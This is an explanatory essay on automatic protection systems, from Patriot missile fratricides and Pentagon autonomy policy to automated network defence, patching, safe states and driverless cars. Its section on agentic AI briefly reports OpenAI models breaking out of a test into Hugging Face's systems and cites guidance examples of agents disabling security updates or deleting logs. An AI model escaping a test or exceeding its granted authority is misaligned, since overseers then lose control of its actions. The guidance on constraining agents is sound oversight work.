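The calculation is a simplification. The record counts only shots, so it omits any false track that crews caught in time. Each flight could also pass several batteries, and the board puts the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per sighting was nearer one in a million. And if Hawley's later account of the F/A-18 is right, the software tracked a missile that did not exist, rather than misreading the aircraft, and heavy traffic then raised the odds that the interceptor would home in on an aircraft.

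A friendly share of 18% also does not prove that automatic fire was the wrong choice. Because missing a missile can do far more harm than firing on a friendly aircraft, a battery guarding a barracks like the one at Dhahran should fire even when the chance of a real missile is well below half. The stronger criticism is that better evidence was easy to get. The board recommended repairing IFF and giving returning aircraft fixed safe corridors, both of which help distinguish aircraft from missiles. It also found that Patriot, airborne radar and Aegis ships shared far less information than people assumed, which left a battery "very much alone".

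### Why the crews believed the machine

Hawley's review for the Army began in 2004, after the general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He traced the shootdowns to choices that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

The Army had automated the engagement without working out which jobs this left for the operators or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix these errors in later versions, and neither training nor tactics accounted for them. Crews learned to react fast and to trust the system "without question". Their training consisted largely of drills they could pass without understanding why the system made a mistake, and the Army often put inexperienced people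 in the key positions.

Automatic mode also limited what even a good operator could do. Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which a person could influence the software's reasoning before it fired. A law passed in 1987 required an "affirmative human decision" before strategic missile defences could fire, and for about 20 years batteries such as Patriot operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Nobody clearly defined that term, and Hawley saw the requirement met by little more than a "warm body" at the console. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

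The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley's group recommended much the same in 2004, but by 2017 Hawley was less hopeful. He wrote that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in correctly, and he was no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be.

Evidence since 2003 gives him some support. The Army now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added oversight to the firing decision. But training did not become much longer, and Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. These results do not show that a much better trained crew would also fail, because the Army has not tried one.

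Hawley supports automatic fire against large salvos of ballistic missiles, because he thinks they could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. He objects to leaving the automatic mode on, with a crew that cannot judge it, when many friendly aircraft are flying.

### When people made the decision

Engagements approved by people have also ended in disaster. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and he gave the order to fire.

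In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier the ship was escorting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. Yemen's Houthi forces had recently been attacking with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's team mistook the returning jets for missiles. The Navy's investigation judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, given all the information available to him. It also found faults in the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, and too little training with the rest of the carrier group.

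In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within a short time. All six crew members ejected and survived. The US military first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but press reports later said a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the shots. If those reports are right, a person made the same mistake three times, in a war where Iran was also attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones.

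These cases don't show whether people make more mistakes than machines, because nobody has counted how often each correctly held fire. As in the Patriot shootdowns, an attack had just happened or seemed likely, identification was unclear, and the people who knew where the friendly aircraft were could not tell the person about to fire. A person with the same poor evidence as the software faces the same base rates, and fear can make that evidence look stronger than it is.

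Human approval helps most when the person has time to get information that the machine lacks, for example from a flight plan or a call to another ship. The captain of the Vincennes had several minutes, so he had a real chance to find out that the aircraft was climbing. A Patriot crew with 22 seconds has almost no chance to find such information unless it is already on the screen.

### The exemption for supervised defence

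The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sorts weapons by what happens after a person switches them on:

- **Semi-autonomous** weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous** weapons select and engage targets themselves, while an operator can watch and stop them.
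- **Autonomous** weapons, the broad category that includes the supervised ones, select and engage targets without further human action.

All of them must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who assesses the situation and decides to switch the weapon on may be exercising enough judgment.

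Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. Supervised defensive systems are exempt if they engage objects, not people, and provide local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower methods. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot meet these conditions in their defensive roles. The need for speed justifies the exemption, as it does every other case of automatic protection.

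The exemption in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* has grown. The 2012 version covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles. The 2023 version adds networked defences whose weapons are not at the base they protect, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships. The last addition stretches the original reason for the exemption, because a failure to fire there would lose equipment and perhaps a mission, but not a crew. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

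Under the directive, an operator's display should also clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such a display would have shown the battalion officer in 2003 that the system would fire once a launcher was ready. The directive also requires a new senior review when an approved weapon moves to a substantially different environment or kind of target, as Safeguard's logic did. But supervised local defence is exempt from that review too, so the rule would probably not have applied to Patriot. The military would still have had to test the system realistically and watch for changes that called for more testing.

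### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Horowitz said the department previously had to reissue, update or cancel its directives once every ten years. The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update.

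The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but does not specify how much time people must have to act. The Patriot crews of 2003 could watch their system and abort its missiles, so they formally had control, but they had only seconds to use it.

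Some commentators want the update to sharpen the categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the same weapon can move between them without a hardware change. The American company Anduril says its Altius drone can complete a mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still approved each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system itself. That would bring more of the decision under the rules, including the classification step, where both Patriot engagements went wrong.

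Congress may write parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require a way for operators to intervene or end an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control, and records of how a system chose its targets. It would also create a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a database could have helped Patriot's crews, who never learned of the errors that testers had already found. Manual control is a less convincing fail-safe for missile defence, because a crew that takes over mid-salvo may be too slow to stop it.

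The draft also proposes a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The Pentagon has a similar plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, concerned weapons with no such supervision. In January the Pentagon ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence but said that today's most advanced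 AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied its request for a stay in a related case.

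The Patriot record bears on both sides' arguments. The military has long used weapons that select and engage their own targets, so autonomy itself is not new. But Phalanx and Patriot apply rules that engineers wrote and tested for a few kinds of target, and Patriot still failed when its surroundings changed. A general-purpose model would have to recognise far more kinds of target in far more places, and its developers could not list its rules for a crew to learn. As of April, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

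## Computer networks: automatic response to attacks

Administrators can usually reverse what network defence software does, for example by unlocking an account or reconnecting a computer within minutes, whereas a missile crew cannot take back an interceptor that has hit. This reversibility has made it easier for security companies to let the software do more on its own, from discarding suspicious traffic to cutting off whole computers and their users. Like a missile battery, the software faces an opponent who can study how it works.

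### Slammer and the time budget

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its copies flooded networks. Cash machines failed, airlines cancelled flights, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals.

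The same group's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put the worm's early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes at that rate. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours for the same growth. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its traffic had filled the networks it was using.

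Network operators reacted quickly by human standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking the one kind of traffic that Slammer used, which relieved the flooding, but even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Blocking this traffic caused unusually little disruption because few essential services relied on it. Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had spread through web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm.

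Two weeks later, a column by Bradner (2003) described "quite a bit of talk" about recognising such attacks and stopping them automatically. Bradner pointed out that three of the Slammer researchers had already shown how hard it would be to react fast enough. There was also a slower remedy, a fix for the flaw that Microsoft had published about six months before the worm appeared.

### How fast intruders move now

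Most intruders are people who break into one computer and then look for more valuable ones. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between first access and the move to a second machine *breakout time*. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The average for 2024 was about 48 minutes. In one intrusion, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), data theft began within four minutes of entry.

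CrowdStrike sells automatic defence, so it gains from alarming figures, and outsiders cannot check them. The figures also exclude intrusions that nobody noticed. If they are roughly right, though, defenders have about half an hour to respond to the average intruder, which is about as long as British nuclear inspectors allow operators for diagnosing a fault, and the fastest intruders leave no time for a person to respond. Many companies also have nobody watching their networks at night, when a reactor control room would still be staffed.

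Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where its Defender software isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert, with no employee involved. Defender spent 102 seconds combining the alerts and choosing a response, another 14 passed before it began to act, and disconnecting the computer took 12. This was fast enough for an average intruder but nearly five times too slow for the 27-second intruder. Microsoft chose the example to advertise the feature, and nobody can know how far the intruder would have got without it.

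### From dropped packets to striking back

Over about 25 years, designers have added one kind of action after another:

| Action | Example | Trigger | Who can undo it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a packet (a small unit of network traffic) | Snort | The traffic matches a rule that a person wrote | An administrator removes the rule, in minutes |
| Quarantine a file | Microsoft Defender Antivirus | The file resembles known malware, or a model scores it as malicious | An administrator restores it, in minutes if the computer still works |
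| Isolate a computer | Microsoft Defender, in preview since 2026 | Several alerts together indicate an attack | Security staff release it at any time, or it expires |
| Disable a user's account | Microsoft Defender | The same | Security staff re-enable it, if they can still log in |
| Patch code | Systems in DARPA's contests | The system finds a flaw and its fix passes tests | A developer reverts the fix, in minutes or days |
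| Strike back | MonsterMind, an alleged American programme | Software judges that traffic is a foreign attack | Possibly nobody, since the damage is on someone else's computer |

Snort, an open-source program from 1998, at first only raised alarms. It later gained a mode in which all traffic passes through it and it discards whatever matches a rule. Discarding legitimate traffic by mistake does little harm, because the sender usually tries again and an administrator can see which rule was responsible.

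Automatic responses that act on files, computers and accounts affect people more directly. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Google Drive stops syncing files when it detects that ransomware has encrypted them. This keeps the damaged copies from replacing the good ones, and the user loses little by waiting for syncing to resume.

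Microsoft widened the scope of its response within a single product. According to SC Media, staff could manually contain a suspicious Windows computer from June 2022, and in October 2023 the company enabled isolation of compromised user accounts. Microsoft turned on the automatic version of this account containment by default. It affects only how other protected computers treat the account, whereas disabling the account stops the person from logging in anywhere in the organisation. In 2026 Microsoft added automatic isolation of whole computers, which blocks nearly all traffic except the link to its security service.

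Automatic counterattacks remain mostly a proposal. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, told the magazine *Wired* that the National Security Agency (NSA) was developing MonsterMind, which would block foreign attacks automatically and could strike back without human involvement. The NSA has not confirmed this. Snowden objected that attackers often work through other people's computers, so an automatic counterattack could hit a hospital in a third country. American law bars private companies from breaking into an attacker's machines. Japan passed a law in 2025 that lets its police and armed forces disable attacking servers, though in principle an independent body must first approve each operation.

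### What 99% confidence means

Defender acts when its combined evidence reaches what Microsoft describes as 99% confidence or higher. This figure measures precision, the share of automatic actions that were justified. At 99%, about 100 of every 10,000 actions would hit a legitimate user or computer. Precision does not measure how many attacks the software misses. Microsoft's own experts help classify the cases behind the figure. New detectors first run in a trial mode that records what they would have done.

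By the decision rule given earlier, a 99% threshold is very strict for a laptop. Suppose isolating a laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, and failing to isolate one that an intruder controls costs $500,000 on average, allowing for the chance that staff would have caught the intruder in time. The software should then act whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.04%. But that could mean up to 2,500 isolations for each real attack, and most companies would switch the feature off well before it reached that rate.

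Mistakenly isolating a server that handles a company's payments might cost $2 million. At that cost, the threshold rises to 80% and Microsoft's caution looks more sensible. Microsoft has so far limited automatic isolation to users' workstations. It also makes isolation temporary and lets customers exempt particular users, devices and network addresses, although it advises against exemptions because they weaken the protection.

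### Cutting off the wrong people

Automatic protection fails most directly when it blocks something essential by mistake. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for malware and quarantined it. Computers at hospitals, universities and police forces restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Restoring a file is easy on a working computer, but these computers needed the file to work.

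Automatic responses can also confuse the people they are meant to help. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In spring 2025 an employee of one organisation typed a password into a fraudulent website. Defender disabled the account within minutes and restricted logins on several devices. The security team didn't know Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in senior managers.

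Enriquez then tested whether an attacker could deliberately trigger the defence. He built a network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder using many of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the local administrator's, and nobody could use the network's central login system. Each action may have been correct for its own account, much as each relay in a grid cascade may correctly protect its own line, but the software did not track how much of the organisation it had already shut down.

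The experiment also shows a weakness in the promise that staff can undo everything. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff re-enable accounts through an online control panel, which requires a working administrator's account. The laboratory had only 18 accounts, far fewer than most companies, and a real company would probably have a separate emergency account. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but generally advises keeping the feature on, because opting out "materially increases risk", and adjusting it for particular groups of devices.

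### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The largest failure of defensive software came from a faulty update, not a mistaken response. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs inside the core of Windows and starts early so that malicious programs cannot load before it. The company sends it small files several times a day with new criteria for spotting attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one that made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20. Windows crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and often crashed again.

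CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost their systems, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Many machines crashed before they could receive a correction, so technicians had to delete the file from them one at a time. About 97% of the affected systems were working again six days after the failure.

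Falcon itself failed, and because it ran in the core of Windows, it crashed the computer. This was neither a missed trip nor a false one, since Falcon had detected no threat. Every copy received the same file, so the file was a common cause of failure, like the bad maintenance that disabled both breakers at the Salem reactor.

The failure was so large because the update went out so fast. Customers could postpone new versions of the Falcon program, but not these files, because the company wanted its criteria to keep pace with attackers. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of its customers' machines, about 85,000 would have crashed and the company could have stopped there. It has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to receive the files. Most customers now wait longer for protection against a new attack, but the delay seems worthwhile unless the attack is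 already spreading as fast as Slammer did.

### Machines that find and fix flaws

These automatic responses contain an attack after it has begun. Repairing the flaw beforehand would remove the need for them, but until recently only people could do that work. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Without human help, seven machines had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, write and install fixes, and prove flaws in their rivals' copies. DARPA marked them down if a fix slowed or broke a program.

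Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it malfunctioned partway through. It then entered a contest against the best human teams and finished last. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the event, so the result did not show that a machine could repair ordinary software.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, came much closer to that. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with older methods of program analysis, and ran them on about 54 million lines of widely used open-source software in which DARPA had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied fixes for 11. A task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4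 million.

The systems worked alone during the contest, but the software's maintainers decide whether to adopt a fix for a real flaw. Their review matters because tests can show that a fix blocks a known attack, but not that it leaves every other use of the program intact. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that AI is "not quite as good" at making patches as at exploiting bugs, which is consistent with the scores.

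### The patching rush of 2026

AI systems now find software flaws much faster than organisations can safely repair them. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at another security company, said emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing.

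Even very reliable patches cause trouble at that volume. If each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disrupting a company's systems, installing 60 a month gives about a 6% chance of at least one disruption, and installing 1,200 gives about a 70% chance. Companies install only the patches for the products they use, often bundled together, but their risk also grows with the number of patches.

The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists that month's failures. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. On 13 November a fault in the FAA's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and an internal NSA network for classified messages failed the next day.

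Accounts differ on how far patching was to blame for the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, tied the NSA's failure directly to it, saying that after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, some patched systems did "not come back up". The NSA itself mentioned only scheduled maintenance. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed hurried fixes. JPMorgan's public explanation, however, was a software bug. Microsoft's outage was a patching failure, though not obviously a rushed one. The company traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause.

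*Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed the outages on pressure to fix many flaws at once in systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change". Clayton told Congress that the outages were unrelated to one another, and Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were "not coincidences". Both can be right if separate organisations made separate mistakes under the same pressure. Officials said there was no evidence that cyberattacks had caused the outages. Days later, Clayton warned that upgrades would cause more disruptions, according to *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’* (Parks, 2026).

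In the public accounts, people rushed to install fixes, and no protective device did so on its own. The rush still resembles automatic protection because it also requires weighing false trips against missed ones. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, according to the security company VulnCheck. Patching everything at once therefore risks outages mostly to fix flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. But defenders cannot tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and Google reported in November that attackers use AI to study patches and work out what they repair. Representative Jim Himes accepted that faster patching might cause more outages and still called it vital.

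### Machine speed or human approval

Robert Enderle, a technology consultant, told CSO Online that human response times are "effectively obsolete" against automated malware and that the defense must be automated too. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute said automatic isolation matters most where security teams are short of staff. He added that an attacker can turn a badly configured system against the administrators and delay their response.

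Government cyber agencies take a more cautious position on AI agents. Their main document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), was written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

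The guidance gives examples of the risks. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent with permission to install patches everywhere might also delete the firewall's logs if asked. In both cases the agent has a useful job but more authority than the job needs.

Guidance from December 2025 on AI in industrial control systems, which the American and Australian agencies helped write, was stricter, saying that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions there. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It asked organisations to start with low-risk uses and expand the agents' autonomy only as confidence grew.

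The two sides disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Enderle was defending a product that picks from a short list of temporary actions, while the agencies were writing about agents that plan their own steps. They do disagree about actions that are both urgent and disruptive, such as disabling an administrator's account. Approval may come too late if an intruder is using the account, but acting without it may lock out the only people who can repair the damage. As with missile crews, approval also helps little if the person woken at night has only the information the software had.

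Limiting the total harm would help more than a general rule for or against human approval. A company could let the software disable up to five accounts an hour, require a person's consent for more, and keep one emergency account out of its reach. In Enriquez's test, that would have left 13 of the 18 accounts working. But an intruder who knew the limit could use it up with decoys first, so the company would still need someone on call. Microsoft already lets customers exempt chosen accounts, and Enriquez called for system-level limits like these.

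In their guidance, the agencies also recommend automatic controls on the agents themselves, with fixed rules that cut an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly and limits that interrupt tasks running too long. Like a reactor's trip system, these controls should be independent of what they control. The agencies say that agents must not be able to override their constraints, change their own privileges or alter the logs.

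## Why protection depends on a known safe state

Security software can isolate a laptop on doubtful evidence because an isolated laptop harms nobody and staff can reconnect it later. Automatic protection is easiest to justify where the device has a state like that to fall back on. To be usable in an emergency, a safe state has to pass four tests:

1. Designers know the state beforehand, since nobody will have time to look for it.
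2. One simple action reaches it, so engineers can build the device from a few parts and test it fully.
3. It lasts without further clever action, which gives people time to find out what went wrong.
4. Entering it by mistake is affordable, because any device that acts on uncertain evidence will sometimes be wrong.

Limiting the harm from mistakes matters most when the evidence is poor. Under the decision rule given earlier, a device whose false trips do as much harm as its failures to trip should act only when the danger is more likely real than not, and its sensors have to be good enough to determine that.

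| Case and protective state | Known beforehand | One simple action | Lasts by itself | Affordable by mistake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor: rods in the core | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The chain reaction stops, but people must still remove decay heat. |
| Grid: line or generator disconnected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | The equipment is safe, but the grid may collapse if many generators disconnect together. |
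| Aircraft: a climb or level flight | Yes | Yes | No | Usually | The manoeuvre ends one danger, and a pilot must then fly on. |
| Stock exchange: trading halted | Yes | Yes | For a while | Usually | A halt gives people time to think, though fear of one can speed up selling. |
| Car: slowed or stopped | Yes | Yes | Not in fast traffic | In town | Phantom braking on a motorway can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. |
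| Missile battery: none | No | No | No | No | Firing and holding fire can both kill. |
| Network: computer or account cut off | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a laptop | Isolation suits a laptop, but not a payments server or the last administrator's account. |

Every case except missile defence has a safe state that designers know in advance and can reach with one action. Problems arise afterwards, when the state does not last or a mistake has serious consequences. A microreactor that loses its decay heat through its walls would pass all four tests, which is a better reason to run it unattended than the quality of its software.

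The safe state can also depend on what has gone wrong. The isolation condenser at Fukushima's Unit 1 failed the first test because its valves had no position that was safe in every accident.

### Missile batteries and aircraft

A missile crew cannot set a sensible firing threshold in advance, because the threshold depends on what the unidentified aircraft is, and the crew does not know that. Suppose the rule counts only lives and the interceptor always works. A battery that might hit a two-man Tornado while guarding a barracks like the one at Dhahran, where 28 soldiers died, should fire when the probability of a real missile exceeds 2 / 30, or about 7%. A ship that might hit an airliner carrying 290 people, and that fears a strike like the one that killed 37 sailors on USS Stark, should fire only when that probability exceeds 290 / 327, or about 89%.

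An aircraft must keep moving to stay up, so its safe states are kinds of motion, such as the wings-level climb at the end of an Auto GCAS recovery. These states last no longer than the fuel. Individual functions can be safe to switch off, as MCAS is, but the aircraft as a whole cannot be safely switched off until it lands.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe device needs a harmless state to enter when it breaks. Where no such state is within reach, engineers make the system fail-operational, so that it keeps working after a fault. If one engine on a twin-engined airliner fails, the other gives the crew time to reach a runway, and regulators limit how far from an airport the plane's route may take it.

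Fail-operational design needs more redundancy because the system has to identify which part has failed. The revised MCAS can safely do nothing when its sensors disagree, so it needs only two. A flight-control system that cannot switch off needs three computers, so that two can outvote a faulty third. Surviving a second fault the same way takes a fourth computer.

Faults shared across components defeat this voting, as they do in a reactor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on the safety of autonomous systems, warns that such faults are common in components that rely on machine learning.

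### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car falls between a reactor, which can be shut down, and an aircraft, which can't stop in flight, because the car can stop but not safely everywhere. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when a trip is abandoned. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 the car has to reach that condition by itself.

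The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Where the car should stop depends on the fault and the road. According to *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, and that there should be a strong incentive for a car stopped there to move on or reach the shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count a stop as a "minimal risk maneuver" if it is made without analysing the surroundings.

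In a 2022 article for Stanford CIS, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith found a circularity in the definition of the minimal risk condition. If it is whatever state a car can reach given its own faults, then every car that manages to stop has reached it, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 disappears. Smith proposed a minimum requirement that the car stop outside any active lane unless the road or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system makes that impossible. A broken driveshaft would excuse a stop in the lane, but a collision with a deer that destroys the sensors would not, because the driving system itself has then failed.

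The floor would require some fail-operational design, since a car that has lost its main sensors still needs enough sensing, steering and power to reach the shoulder. It also makes the retreat more complicated, and a complicated retreat can go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among incidents in which stopping, or failing to stop properly, caused harm. The roadside was a better place to park, but moving there was dangerous because the software had not identified what the car had hit.

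Rule-makers have so far left the question mostly open. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A working document for those rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, listed stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space as possible end states. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, noted that the text neither defined an unsafe place to stop nor required companies to report a car that stopped in one.

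### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

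Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar figure. This figure almost certainly counts stops, not cars, because Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two for each car in the area. The total includes ordinary traffic delays. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in about 60 someone had to fetch it.

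SFCTA reports that at least three of the stopped cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

The stop was simple and the designers had planned it, but it could not last without help, because a car waiting for confirmation needed a person to set it moving again. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose each request takes a minute, so the assistants can answer 70 a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait nearly nine minutes.

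Pausing also failed the test of tolerable mistakes, for a similar reason. One car that pauses needlessly at a junction is a nuisance, but the power cut made hundreds pause in the same hours, just as high voltage made Spain's generators disconnect together. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others and argued that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

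Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there request help less often, but other problems have stopped its cars. In July 2026, cars idling in Fourth of July gridlock ran out of battery, because they use power even when standing still, and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The mayor then asked the state for tighter rules during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

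### Run-time assurance

A safe state also lets engineers use a controller that nobody fully trusts. Run-time assurance, the design behind Auto GCAS, pairs such a controller with a simple monitor and a proven backup. The best-known version is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed with colleagues in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such techniques become more important as controllers start to include machine learning.

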